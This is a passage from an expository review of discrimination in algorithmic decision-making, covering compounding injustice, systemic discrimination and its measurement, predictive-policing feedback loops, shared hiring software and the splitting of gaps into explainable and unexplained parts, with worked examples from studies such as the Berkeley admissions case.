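This account explains why ethnicity seems a worse reason for refusal than a lack of savings, but it is harder to apply when ethnicity is one hidden term in a score and neither Beth nor the loan officer knows that it affected the result. Lennie (2025) objects in a doctoral thesis that accounts based on demeaning treatment don't fully capture how people's social surroundings affect their autonomy. Repeated refusals could determine where Beth lives and what work she can take, even if no single refusal expressed contempt for her.

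Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, gives a second account, which also covers the savings rule. She distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate, such as biased performance reviews, from injustice that causes the facts that data correctly records. Better data would remove the first problem but not the second. For example, if employers underpaid people in Beth's group, many people in the group will have no savings and may really be more likely to default.

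Hellman's clearest example is an insurer that charges a victim of domestic abuse more for life insurance because she is more likely to die. The higher price accurately reflects her risk, but it adds a financial harm to the original one. Hellman calls this compounding injustice, which happens when someone bases a decision on an injustice, or on its immediate result, and makes the harm worse. An employer does this when it rejects an applicant whose lack of skills results from the state underfunding her school. The employer didn't cause the injustice, but Hellman holds it partly responsible for extending the harm, because it chose which criteria to use and how much weight to give them.

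If Beth has no savings, the lender should still put her risk at 10%, whatever the cause. But Hellman gives the lender a moral reason not to refuse her, which other reasons can outweigh. The lender would lose $400 on average, and Beth would be worse off if she took a loan she couldn't repay. Hellman doesn't say how to weigh these reasons against each other, so her principle might lead one lender to approve the loan, another to offer a smaller one, and a third to refuse with regret.

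Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, credits predictive algorithms with avoiding many of the mistakes that human predictors keep making. Hellman's objection applies even to a model that makes none of them. She thinks big data and machine learning increase the scale of an existing wrong. People compounded injustice with simpler records too, but organisations now base more decisions on more data. In her example, a lender stops using income because discrimination at work has lowered black applicants' pay. A model then finds other predictors, namely credit history, health and marital status, which may carry over the effects of the same discrimination.

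The principle is also hard to apply to individuals. It protects victims of injustice, and not everyone in Beth's group is one. Beth may have no savings because employers underpaid her, or because she spent a large inheritance. Ann may have been underpaid too. If the lender can't find out what happened, it could assume that Beth is probably a victim because most people in her group are, but then it would again be judging her by a group average, this time in her favour.

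## Systemic discrimination: policies, institutions and earlier decisions

If Beth has no savings because employers underpaid her, a lender that refuses everyone without savings will refuse her. The lender's rule is the same for every group, so it would pass an attribute-swap test. The unequal treatment came earlier, from the employers. Many social scientists would call the resulting gap between Ann's group and Beth's systemic discrimination. The 2019 survey uses the term for policies, customs or behaviours built into an organisation, so some cases fit only one of the two meanings.

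### Two meanings of "systemic"

The survey's example comes from the sociologist Lauren Rivera, who interviewed 120 people involved in hiring for elite US law firms, investment banks and consultancies. In her 2012 article, more than half of them ranked cultural fit as the most important criterion in an interview. They often judged fit by whether a candidate shared their pastimes and experiences. People from wealthy families are more likely to have rowed or skied, so a firm that hires for fit keeps hiring people like those it already employs, even if no interviewer dislikes anyone. These differences in pastimes follow social class at least as much as race or sex, so the study illustrates how a custom excludes people better than it illustrates discrimination by a protected attribute.

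US enforcement officials use "systemic" partly to describe scale. The EEOC calls discrimination systemic when a pattern, practice or policy has a broad effect on a company, an occupation or a region. Systemic discrimination in this sense can include direct discrimination. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies to find which ones repeatedly favoured some applicants' names over others. Despite its title, the study tests for direct discrimination, with enough applications to each company to show a pattern.

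In *Systemic Discrimination*, the economists Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) use the term for the part of a disparity in one decision that results from discrimination in other decisions. Sociologists had already described two ways this happens. In "past-in-present" discrimination, an earlier decision affects a later one, as when a refused loan leaves a family with less wealth at the time of the later decision. In "side-effect" discrimination, unequal treatment in one area, such as policing, affects another, such as work.

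Suppose a rule in a company manual requires managers to hire only men. The rule fits the survey's definition of systemic discrimination because it is a policy, but economists would call it direct discrimination because it uses sex itself. Now suppose one teacher marks girls down and a college admits students by their marks. Economists would call the resulting gap in admissions systemic, even though the teacher is not following a policy or custom. Their definition is narrower, but it identifies a decision that somebody could change, and it allows measurement.

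### Splitting a gap into direct and systemic parts

In the October 2024 draft of *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren and colleagues treat society as a network of decisions, each of which can affect what later decision-makers see. A researcher picks one decision to study and compares people from two groups who started out equally qualified. The difference in how they fare is total discrimination:

total discrimination = direct discrimination + systemic discrimination

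The direct part comes from treating identical files differently. The systemic part comes from the files themselves differing because somebody discriminated earlier.

One of their examples concerns screening for bowel cancer. A nurse takes a patient's medical history and records a low, medium or high risk, and a doctor who reads the file decides whether to recommend a test. Suppose that Black and white patients tell the nurse the same things, but the nurse takes the white patients' answers more seriously. The doctor then screens white patients with a medium or high risk, but Black patients only with a high risk. The percentages here are made up:

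| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse records low risk | 40% | 60% |
| Nurse records medium risk | 30% | 20% |
| Nurse records high risk | 30% | 20% |
| Screened if the doctor tests medium and high | 60% | 40% |
| Screened if the doctor tests only high | 30% | 20% |

The doctor screens 60% of white patients and 20% of Black patients, so total discrimination is 40 percentage points. To find the systemic part, a researcher applies the same rule to both groups. Under the rule for white patients, 60% of white patients and 40% of Black patients get a test, so the systemic part is 20 points and the direct part is the other 20. Under the stricter rule for Black patients, the figures are 30% and 20%, so the systemic part is 10 points and the direct part is 30. Both splits are correct, and they differ because the nurse's bias matters more when the doctor pays attention to medium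 scores. Bohren and colleagues also allow an average of the two, which here gives 25 points direct and 15 systemic.

Bias at one stage doesn't always affect the next. If the nurse only moved patients between the medium and high categories, and the doctor tested everyone in both, the nurse's bias would change the patients' files but not their treatment. Adding up the discrimination found at each stage can therefore give the wrong total.

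### Who counts as equally qualified

The reference qualification is the measure a researcher uses to count two people as equally qualified before comparing their treatment. In another version of the cancer example, three economists study the same clinic with three different measures and reach conflicting results.

| What the economist keeps equal | How often white patients are screened, compared with Black patients |
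|---|---|
| The file that the doctor reads | Somewhat less often |
| The history that the patient tells the nurse | Slightly more often |
| Whether the patient has cancer | Much more often |

In this version, the doctor partly corrects for the nurse's bias, so a white patient is less likely to get a test than a Black patient with the same file. The correction is too small to cancel the bias. When the economist compares patients who told the nurse the same things, Black patients are still less likely to get a test. The gap is widest among patients who have cancer, because Black patients' parents and grandparents saw doctors less, so the patients less often know whether those relatives had cancer.

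None of the three has made a mistake. An economist who compares only people with the same information in the doctor's file can find only direct discrimination, because any earlier bias is already in the file. At the other extreme, a researcher who treats everyone as equally qualified counts the whole acceptance gap as discrimination. Depending on who is compared, measured discrimination in the earlier bank example could be anything from zero to the full gap of 0.15, without any change in the bank's conduct. Similarly, the diploma rule in *Griggs v. Duke Power* treated workers with the same schooling alike, but treated workers with the same ability to do the job differently if their schooling differed.

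Researchers can produce a large or small figure for systemic discrimination by choosing the comparison they like. Bohren and colleagues respond that every study of discrimination already makes such a choice, usually without saying so. Their framework doesn't settle which choice is right, so a figure for systemic discrimination means little unless its author states the reference qualification. For example, if women ask for raises less often because of how they grew up, a researcher can include that history and count the resulting pay gap as systemic discrimination, or leave it out and count none.

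### Worse information and fewer opportunities

Systemic discrimination has an informational source when equally capable people end up with different evidence of their ability. For example, a borrower whom banks used to turn away may be able to repay but have no credit history to prove it. Systemic discrimination has a technological source when earlier discrimination changes the ability itself. "Technological" here refers to how people become productive, not to computers. If low pay left Beth without savings, she may really be more likely to default.

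One kind of informational problem is biased evidence. Black defendants are less likely to have a clean record than white defendants with the same likelihood of offending before trial, partly because police stop and charge Black people more often. A judge who knows this can give the record less weight, but only by taking race into account. In the economists' terms, the judge would offset systemic discrimination with direct discrimination in the other direction. A model can't make this correction if race isn't among its inputs.

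Sometimes the evidence is less precise for one group, like the unreliable test scores in Aigner and Cain's example. Changing the decision rule can't fix this, so the employer has to collect better information about that group or discard some of what it knows about everyone else.

Better evidence wouldn't help people who missed out on training, because it would only confirm that they have fewer skills. A quota may do more here than in simpler theories, in which the gap returns as soon as the quota ends. Bohren and colleagues cite a study by De Sousa and Niederle of a rule requiring French chess teams to include a minimum number of women. Women's play improved across France but not in other countries, presumably because French clubs now had a reason to train women.

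Systemic and statistical discrimination are easy to confuse because both start from differences between groups, and a single decision can involve both. An employer who discriminates statistically judges an applicant partly by the average for their group. With systemic discrimination, the employer can judge every application in the same way, but earlier policies or decisions have already weakened the applications of some groups.

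### The iterated audit

An ordinary name-swap experiment can't detect systemic discrimination, because it gives everyone the same résumé. Bohren and colleagues devised the iterated audit to fix this by adding a third set of résumés:

- Set A has white-sounding names and the work experience that white applicants typically get.
- Set B has Black-sounding names and the same experience as set A.
- Set C has Black-sounding names and the work experience that equally qualified Black applicants typically get.

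The difference between A and B is direct discrimination, the difference between B and C is systemic, and the difference between A and C is the total.

An earlier version of the paper, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), tried this on 208 US hiring managers. It based the amount of experience in each set on an experiment published by the sociologist Devah Pager in 2003, in which 34% of white applicants and 14% of equally qualified Black applicants got past the first stage for entry-level jobs. A third of the résumés in sets A and B therefore listed an entry-level job, compared with a sixth in set C. Each manager rated four résumés from 1 to 10 for how likely they were to hire the person.

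Managers rated set C 0.46 points below set A, which is 19% of a standard deviation (the typical spread of the ratings). Only 0.08 points of that was direct discrimination, too little to distinguish from zero. The other 0.39 was systemic, but that estimate was only borderline statistically significant, so the evidence for the total is stronger than the evidence for the split. The researchers had told the managers about Pager's findings beforehand, so the managers marked Black applicants down for lacking experience even though they knew that discrimination had limited that experience.

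A second experiment in the December 2023 revision of that version removed any prejudice that managers might bring by assigning workers at random to group *a* or group *b*. The workers counted zeros in tables of digits. Other participants, the recommenders, predicted each worker's performance from a score that was biased upwards for group *a* and downwards for group *b*. Some recommenders knew each worker's group and exactly how the bias worked, and could earn more by correcting for it, but they corrected only part of it. Another set of participants, who saw the recommenders' predictions instead of the scores, made no significant correction. People seem to credit a good result to the person even when they know that luck or bias produced it.

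The losses may also fall hardest on the best candidates, because a weak candidate loses little when a manager doesn't see their test result. Chicago Booth's *We've Been Underestimating Discrimination* describes another early experiment, in which recruiters recommended 64% of men but 36% of equally qualified women, and hiring managers saw test results only for people the recruiters had recommended. Among candidates who scored 2 out of 6, both men and women had less than a one in five chance of a job. Among those with a perfect 6, women had a one in four chance and men nearly one in two.

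### How a missed first job costs a second

The published paper replaced these studies with two field experiments. In the first, described in the 2024 draft, Bohren and colleagues sent fictitious applications to employers in the car industry. They chose that industry because Kline and colleagues had found that it had the largest racial gap in callbacks, so the results don't represent employers in general. Some résumés listed one earlier job in the same line of work and others listed none.

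| | White-sounding name | Black-sounding name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier job | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| One earlier job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

An earlier job more than doubled the callback rate for applicants with Black-sounding names and raised it by about a fifth for the others. The applicants who gain most from a first job therefore have the most trouble getting one. An audit that used only experienced applicants, as many do, would find a gap of 4 points but could not show how an earlier job changes each group's callback rate.

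How much the first round matters later depends on how many jobs there are to apply for. The researchers counted local openings, and asked 107 hiring managers in the industry how many callbacks lead to a job. The managers' answer was 55% for applicants without experience, with no clear difference by race. If every application is independent, the chance of getting a first job after *n* applications is

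1 − (1 − callback rate × 0.55)ⁿ

Putting in the callback rates for inexperienced applicants gives roughly these results:

| Number of openings | White applicants who get a first job | Black applicants who get a first job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 14% | 12 points |
| 8 | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 98% | 2 points |

The gap in experience is widest when the number of openings is moderate, because hardly anyone gets experience when there are very few and almost everyone eventually does when there are very many. The median area in the study had eight openings. At that level, Bohren and colleagues estimate that total discrimination in the second round was nearly double the direct part. They conclude that help with first jobs would do the most good in places with a moderate number of openings. The estimate is less reliable than the callback rates because it is based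 on what managers said about hiring rather than on actual hires.

### Letters of recommendation written by a language model

The other field experiment concerned jobs in science and technology. Earlier research had found that people describe men and women differently in letters of recommendation, but real letters also describe different careers. To remove that difference, Bohren and colleagues had a language model write letters from résumés that were identical except for a male or female name. In the letters, Matthew "independently spearheaded projects", while Emily "reliably developed and maintained software applications".

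They then recruited 296 hiring managers, who each rated four candidates and estimated an hourly wage. In set A, candidates had male names and letters written for men. Set B had the same letters with the names and pronouns changed to female ones. Set C had female names and letters written for women. The differences appear here as percentages of a standard deviation, with a positive figure meaning worse treatment of women:

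| | Likelihood of hiring | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Total (A minus C) | 28.6 | 31.4 |
| Direct (A minus B) | 2.0 | −11.3 |
| Systemic (B minus C) | 26.6 | 42.7 |

Managers slightly preferred to pay women more when the letters were the same, although neither direct difference was statistically significant. The whole disadvantage came from the letters. The gap hardly changed when the researchers scored the letters for traits such as leadership and ability and controlled for those scores. An employer who searched the letters for suspect words would probably not have found the problem.

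This result is more relevant to automated decisions than the first one, because a machine wrote the biased document. A company's hiring software could pass a name-swap test and still disadvantage women whose letters came from a biased writing tool. The size of the effect is specific to that model and those prompts, and newer models may write more even-handed letters.

### A target that records unequal access

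Earlier discrimination can enter a trained model through its target, the outcome the model learns to predict. The best-known example comes from a 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and three co-authors, who examined a model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses. The model didn't use race. It predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

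Obermeyer and his co-authors used health records to compare patients with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The cost predictions were about right for both groups, but the health system spent roughly $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care. This lower spending gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients, which made them less likely to qualify for help.

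Someone who took expected cost as the reference qualification would have found no discrimination here, but the gap was large when health was the reference. Choosing patients by health would have raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The developer confirmed the result on its own national data, then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined cost with health. The new target cut the measured bias by 84% without adding race to the model. Changing the target worked because the hospitals had the necessary data.

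### Predictions that produce their own data

A model can also add to the bias in its future training data, for example when police patrol more in areas where it predicts crime. PredPol, a company later renamed Geolitica, sold police forces a model that seismologists had developed to predict aftershocks. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted risk of further crimes nearby. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) explains that the method suits earthquakes better than crime because seismographs detect earthquakes wherever they happen, while police record more crime where they patrol.

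Suppose that two districts each have 100 crimes a month, and residents report 20 of them in each. The police have one patrol, which discovers another 15 crimes in whichever district it patrols. The old records happen by chance to show 55 crimes in the North and 45 in the South, and the model sends the patrol to the district with more recorded crime.

| | Recorded in the North | Recorded in the South |
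|---|---|---|
| At the start | 55 | 45 |
| After one month | 90 | 65 |
| After twelve months | 475 | 285 |

After a year, the records show two-thirds more crime in the North, although the districts are identical. The patrol never goes to the South, so nothing it finds can correct the mistake. *FairSense* (2025) points out that a short-lived rise in crime or one inaccurate prediction is enough to start such a loop. Years of heavier policing in minority districts would start one that keeps sending patrols back to those districts.

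Police could train the model only on crimes that residents report, leaving out those that officers find on patrol. The data would still depend on who calls the police. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a British study, lists differences in reporting among the remaining problems and warns that arrests are a poor measure of offending.

Most of the measurements come from simulations. Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a model of PredPol's type on drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and found that it would have sent police to Black residents about twice as often as to white residents, although surveys suggested that the groups used drugs at similar rates. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared three models on data from Baltimore. PredPol was generally the fairest,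 both between races and between neighbourhoods, but in most scenarios its gap between neighbourhoods and one measure of its racial bias grew faster than those of the other models. A city that tested the models only at launch could choose PredPol for its fairness and miss the widening gap.

There is less evidence from real deployments. The British study cites an investigation by the news outlet The Markup, which found that PredPol often made far more predictions for neighbourhoods that weren't mostly white than for those that were, sometimes by orders of magnitude. The investigation establishes a disparity in the software's recommendations to police, but it doesn't show how much of that disparity came from a feedback loop and how much was in the crime records from the beginning.

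### One vendor, many employers

When employers buy screening software from the same company, one model's faults can hurt an applicant's chances at many of them, as the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* alleges. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records from one such vendor, pymetrics, from 2018 to 2022. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers.

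Applicants to these employers play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust and planning ability. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database, then recommends applicants who score above 0.5. This target has a weakness like that of the health-cost model, because the company's earlier decisions determined who its current employees are. Employers usually reject applicants who aren't recommended, and pymetrics reuses a person's results for 330 days, so one bad session can count against them in other applications during that time.

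Across all jobs, the recommendations pass the four-fifths rule. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But companies hire for particular jobs, and when Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately, 10.6% of the positions they could test fell short of the rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. About 26% of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. Pooling the jobs hid these disparities because a model that disadvantages a group in one job can offset a model that favours it in another. Pymetrics tries to remove such disparities from every model before using it, and the games contain no names, addresses or dialect.

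These figures show unequal results but not their cause. About 60% of applicants didn't state their race. The researchers also had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so they couldn't tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well.

Bommasani and colleagues also counted the people whom the software rejected from every position they applied for. They made up 10% of those who applied for four positions and 4% of those who applied for ten. The average rejection rate was 41.8%. At that rate, independent decisions would have rejected about 3% of people from all four positions and about 2 in 10,000 from all ten. A more careful comparison, using each position's own rejection rate, also found far more repeated rejection than chance would produce. In the 83,000 applications that Kline and colleagues sent to companies with no common vendor, repeated rejection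 was no more frequent than chance would produce.

That contrast is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. Employers who judged independently would still tend to reject the same weak candidates, so some of the excess at pymetrics may reflect differences among the applicants rather than the shared software. Determining how much would require data on how people perform at work.

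*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared model doesn't necessarily shut people out. If firms rank candidates and each hires from the top, the highest-ranked candidates soon have jobs, and someone passed over by one firm can move up the list for the next. But the paper acknowledges that this doesn't hold when every firm applies the same fixed cut-off, and that a person then has more chances if firms use different models. Pymetrics' cut-off of 0.5 is closer to that case, although employers still choose among the people it recommends.

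Applying for more jobs reduces the risk of being rejected everywhere, up to a point. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. Real applicants apply for far fewer jobs. In a more realistic simulation, people had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

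Repeated rejection isn't necessarily discrimination in the legal sense. The people whom the software rejects everywhere may share only the way they play the games, and no law protects people for playing slowly or cautiously. They can still suffer the kind of loss that the car-industry experiment measured, because the longer they are out of work, the harder it is to get an interview.

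## Explainable and unexplainable discrimination: which part of a gap is justified

Pymetrics' models recommended white applicants more often than Black applicants, but the two rates don't show how much of the difference was justified. In the 2019 survey, "explainable" discrimination is the part of a gap that an acceptable attribute accounts for, and "unexplainable" discrimination is the rest.

A gap is "explainable" here if it has an acceptable reason. The term is unrelated to explainable AI, the field that tries to show how a model reaches its output. The rule that iTutorGroup allegedly used was easy to understand, but the gap it produced had no acceptable reason. A neural network that nobody can interpret could still produce a gap that differences in experience fully justify.

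### Splitting an admissions gap in two

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, showed how to put a number on each part:

acceptance gap = explainable part + bad part

They use "bad" for what the survey calls unexplainable discrimination. Their example is an imaginary university that has two programmes, medicine and computer science, and receives 1,000 applications from each sex. The programme is the explanatory attribute, meaning someone has ruled a gap acceptable to the extent that it results from men and women applying to different programmes.

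| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in medicine | 120 of 800 (15%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Accepted in computer science | 70 of 200 (35%) | 360 of 800 (45%) |
| Accepted overall | 190 of 1,000 (19%) | 410 of 1,000 (41%) |

The 22-percentage-point gap has two causes. Each programme's acceptance rate is 10 points higher for men than for women, and most women apply to medicine, which accepts a smaller share of applicants of either sex.

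To separate the two, one needs a corrected acceptance rate for each programme, the rate it would have applied to everyone if it had treated the sexes alike. Žliobaitė and colleagues take the midpoint between the men's rate and the women's rate, which gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. The explainable part is then the sum, over the programmes, of

(share of men who apply there − share of women who apply there) × corrected rate

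Here that comes to (0.2 − 0.8) × 20% + (0.8 − 0.2) × 40% = −12 + 24 = 12 points. A university that used the corrected rates would still accept 36% of men and 24% of women. The other 10 points of the original gap are bad discrimination.

The overall gap can appear to favour women even when each programme favours men. Suppose the acceptance rates stay the same, but 80% of the men and only 20% of the women apply to medicine. The university then accepts 31% of women and 29% of men, although each programme's acceptance rate is still 10 points higher for men. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The formula gives an explainable part of −12 points and a bad part of 10 points.

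### Which rate would have been fair?

Žliobaitė and colleagues use the midpoint because they assume that the decision-maker first scores everyone fairly, then adds a fixed bonus to men's scores and subtracts the same amount from women's. In their simulation, scores are spread evenly from 1 to 100, and a fair medical programme would accept scores above 80. With a bonus and penalty of 5 points, men get in with scores above 75 and women need more than 85, which produces the 25% and 15% acceptance rates in the table. If men and women are equally able, the fair rate is halfway between the two.

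An alternative is the pooled rate, the share of all applicants that each programme actually accepted. Medicine accepted 170 of 1,000 (17%), and computer science accepted 430 of 1,000 (43%; the paper's text gives 44%, but its table adds up to 430). With these rates, the explainable part rises to 0.6 × (43 − 17) = 15.6 points, and the bad part falls from 10 points to 6.4.

Žliobaitė and colleagues reject pooled rates because medicine's rate is low partly because most of its applicants were women, whom the programme marked down. Pooled rates therefore attribute an extra 3.6 points of the gap to women's choice of programme, when those points come from past discrimination against them. A model trained on these records without data on sex would make the same mistake. It would accept 17% of applicants in medicine and 43% in computer science, and 3.6 points of its gap between men and women would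 be the redlining effect. The formula from the two-district example gives the same figure: 10 × (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 3.6.

But the pooled rate is the right one to use when the number of places is fixed. If medicine has exactly 170 places and computer science has 430, a university that stops favouring men will accept 17% of each sex in medicine and 43% in computer science, and its gap will fall to 15.6 points, not 12. The midpoint suits a bank that lends to everyone who meets a standard. Žliobaitė and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number of places may be more realistic for university admissions, yet they use the midpoint in their university example. The same records therefore contain 10 points of bad discrimination if the university could have admitted more medical students, and 6.4 points if it could not.

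### Berkeley in 1973

The best-known real case is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined 12,763 applications, of which 8,442 came from men and 4,321 from women, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications:

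| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted | Women who applied | Men who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |
| All six | 30% | 45% | 1,835 | 2,691 |

Four of the six departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A or B, which admitted most of their applicants.

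In the imaginary university, it makes no difference whether one uses the men's rates, the women's rates or the midpoint, because both programmes favour men by the same amount. Berkeley's departments were less uniform, so the choice matters. The formula splits the gap of 14.2 points like this:

| Corrected rate | Explainable part | Bad part |
|---|---|---|
| Men's rate | 14.2 | 0.0 |
| Pooled rate | 15.5 | −1.3 |
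| Midpoint | 17.7 | −3.5 |
| Women's rate | 21.2 | −7.0 |

A negative bad part means that the departments favoured women. None of the four versions indicates discrimination against women, but only some indicate discrimination against men. The results differ mainly because of department A, where the admission rate was 20 percentage points higher for women than for men. Using the men's rates as the standard weights this difference by the share of all female applicants who applied there (6%), while using the women's rates weights it by the share of all male applicants who did (31%). Freedman and colleagues instead weight each department by its total number of applicants and get admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women.

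Žliobaitė and colleagues say that the case "concludes that there was no discrimination", which is too strong, because the table doesn't show how well qualified the applicants were. If the 108 women who applied to department A were much better qualified than the men, an 82% admission rate might have been too low. Any bad part calculated with the formula is uncertain for the same reason. If the men who applied to the imaginary medical programme had better test scores than the women, the scores would explain some of the 10 points, but the calculation didn't include them. The survey treats unexplained differences as illegal, but a difference can also be unexplained because the records lack the relevant fact.

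### Conditional parity

The standard behind this method has a name of its own. A decision satisfies conditional parity if, among people with the same value of the explanatory attribute, every group has the same chance of a favourable result:

P(+ | men, e) = P(+ | women, e) for every value e

*On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (Ritov, Sun and Zhao, 2017) illustrates conditional parity with a woman at a consulting firm who complains that she is treated worse than men in her position. By choosing that comparison, she implicitly allows the firm to treat people in other positions differently. Several other fairness standards are special cases of conditional parity. If nothing is held equal, it requires an acceptance gap of zero. If the true outcome is held equal, such as whether a borrower would repay, it becomes equalised odds.

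Conditional parity is stricter than requiring the bad part to be zero. Calculated with the men's rates, Berkeley's bad part is zero only because women's advantage in department A and their smaller advantages in some other departments cancel men's advantages in C and E. Trying to fix a gap can also produce differences that cancel. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (2020) found that equalising men's and women's overall rates in a dataset of US incomes increased the difference between the sexes among American Indians, with all three kinds of model tested.

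In another respect, conditional parity is too weak. A model that accepts 17% of medical applicants and 43% of computer science applicants, regardless of sex, satisfies it but still passes on 3.6 points of past discrimination. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore also require each programme's acceptance rate to equal the corrected rate.

Ritov and colleagues also warn that the standard becomes meaningless if the attribute held equal is a proxy for a protected one. Car insurers in the United States have charged more in mostly minority neighbourhoods for decades and defend this by citing a higher risk of accidents. If postcode counts as an acceptable explanation, a company that charges everyone in a postcode the same price passes the test, no matter how much more it charges in mostly minority postcodes.

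### Repairing the training data

Earlier methods for removing discrimination from training data, such as those in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011), aimed for equal overall acceptance rates and did not set aside an explainable part of the gap. In the imaginary university, that would mean accepting 30% of men and 30% of women. If both programmes adjusted their rates by the same amount, medicine would accept 26% of women and 14% of men, and computer science would accept 46% of women and 34% of men. Men's 10-point advantage in each programme would become a 12-point advantage for women. Žliobaitė and colleagues call this reverse discrimination, and it would occur even if the programmes had treated everyone equally to begin with.

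They adapted two existing techniques to remove only the bad part. The first, local massaging, changes some of the recorded decisions:

1. Split the records by the explanatory attribute, here the programme.
2. Work out the corrected rate for each programme, and how many decisions each sex is above or below it.
3. Train a model on each programme's records to estimate every applicant's chance of acceptance, then rank the men and the women separately.
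4. Relabel the rejected women who came closest to acceptance as accepted, and the accepted men who came closest to rejection as rejected, until both sexes reach the corrected rate.
5. Train the final model on the altered records.

The repair accepts 40 more women and 10 fewer men in medicine, and 10 more women and 40 fewer men in computer science. This changes 100 of the 2,000 decisions and leaves 36% of men and 24% of women accepted. It affects borderline applicants because a fixed bonus or penalty changes the result only for people near the pass mark.

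The second technique, local preferential sampling, leaves every decision unchanged but alters how often the borderline records appear. It deletes the records of women who were narrowly rejected and men who were narrowly accepted, and duplicates those of women who were narrowly accepted and men who were narrowly rejected. Raising the acceptance rate for women in medicine to 20% requires deleting 40 rejected women and duplicating 40 accepted ones. The paper's pseudo-code halves both numbers, which would raise the rate only to 17.5%, so anyone who implements it should check the rates afterwards.

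Žliobaitė and colleagues tested both techniques on 15,696 records from the US income dataset and 60,420 from a Dutch census. On the US records, the unexplainable part of the gap fell to nearly zero with almost every choice of explanatory attribute, but the results on the Dutch records were weaker. Accuracy, measured against the original labels, dropped by at most 5%. Part of that drop doesn't reflect real errors, because a model that no longer discriminates will disagree with some labels that resulted from discrimination.

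### Discrimination that the formula counts as explained

The method depends on three stated assumptions. The law or an expert must specify the protected and explanatory attributes. The explanatory attribute must be related to the protected one and carry objective information about the outcome. Any bad discrimination in the historical records must be direct, with no redlining by the people who made the past decisions.

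The last assumption is the most restrictive. In the two-district example, loan officers approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B in both districts. If we use the district as the explanatory attribute, the corrected rate is 50% in both. The explainable part is then zero, and the whole 20-point gap counts as bad discrimination. The formula gives the right answer even though the district is a poor explanation.

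Suppose instead that the officers never looked at any applicant's group, but approved 60% of applicants in the North and 40% in the South because most of group B lived in the South. The gap is now 12 points, and the formula classes all 12 as explainable. The banks did the same in the case that gave redlining its name. An auditor who applied the method to their records, with neighbourhood as the explanatory attribute, would find no unexplainable discrimination.

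Treating several attributes as explanatory also makes it harder to find people to compare. A salary might reasonably depend on both hours and experience, so the auditor has to compare people who match on both. Each added attribute leaves fewer matches. If everybody is unique, there is nobody to compare them with, and the measured discrimination disappears. Žliobaitė and colleagues avoided this by sorting people into between 5 and 16 clusters of similar records. When sorting, they left out sex, as well as marital status, relationship and occupation, which were too closely tied to sex. But the result then also depends on the number of clusters and the choice of which attributes to leave out.

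### Working hours and the Adult dataset

The survey's example of explainable discrimination comes from the Adult census dataset, which also supplied the US records in these tests. Mehrabi and colleagues attribute the whole difference in income between men and women to hours worked. Žliobaitė and colleagues make the weaker claim that hours explain some of the difference, and they still measure a bad part after accounting for hours. If hours were the whole reason, men and women who worked the same hours would be equally likely to have high incomes.

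Their summary table also has the wrong units:

| | Hours per week | "Annual income (K$)" |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 36.4 | 10.9 |
| Men | 42.4 | 30.4 |
| Everyone | 40.4 | 23.9 |

The Adult dataset records only whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year (*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, 2021), so the last column gives the percentage of people above that line instead of an average income. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) reports that 30.4% of the men and 10.9% of the women are above it, and *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) puts the share for everyone at about 24%.

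Men in Adult were nearly three times as likely as women to pass a high income threshold, and they worked 16% more hours. A reader who mistakes the column for dollars will think that men earned nearly three times as much, but even a modest difference in pay can have a large effect on how many people pass a high threshold. Adult doesn't give actual incomes, so it can't be used to work out how much of the difference in average pay comes from hours.

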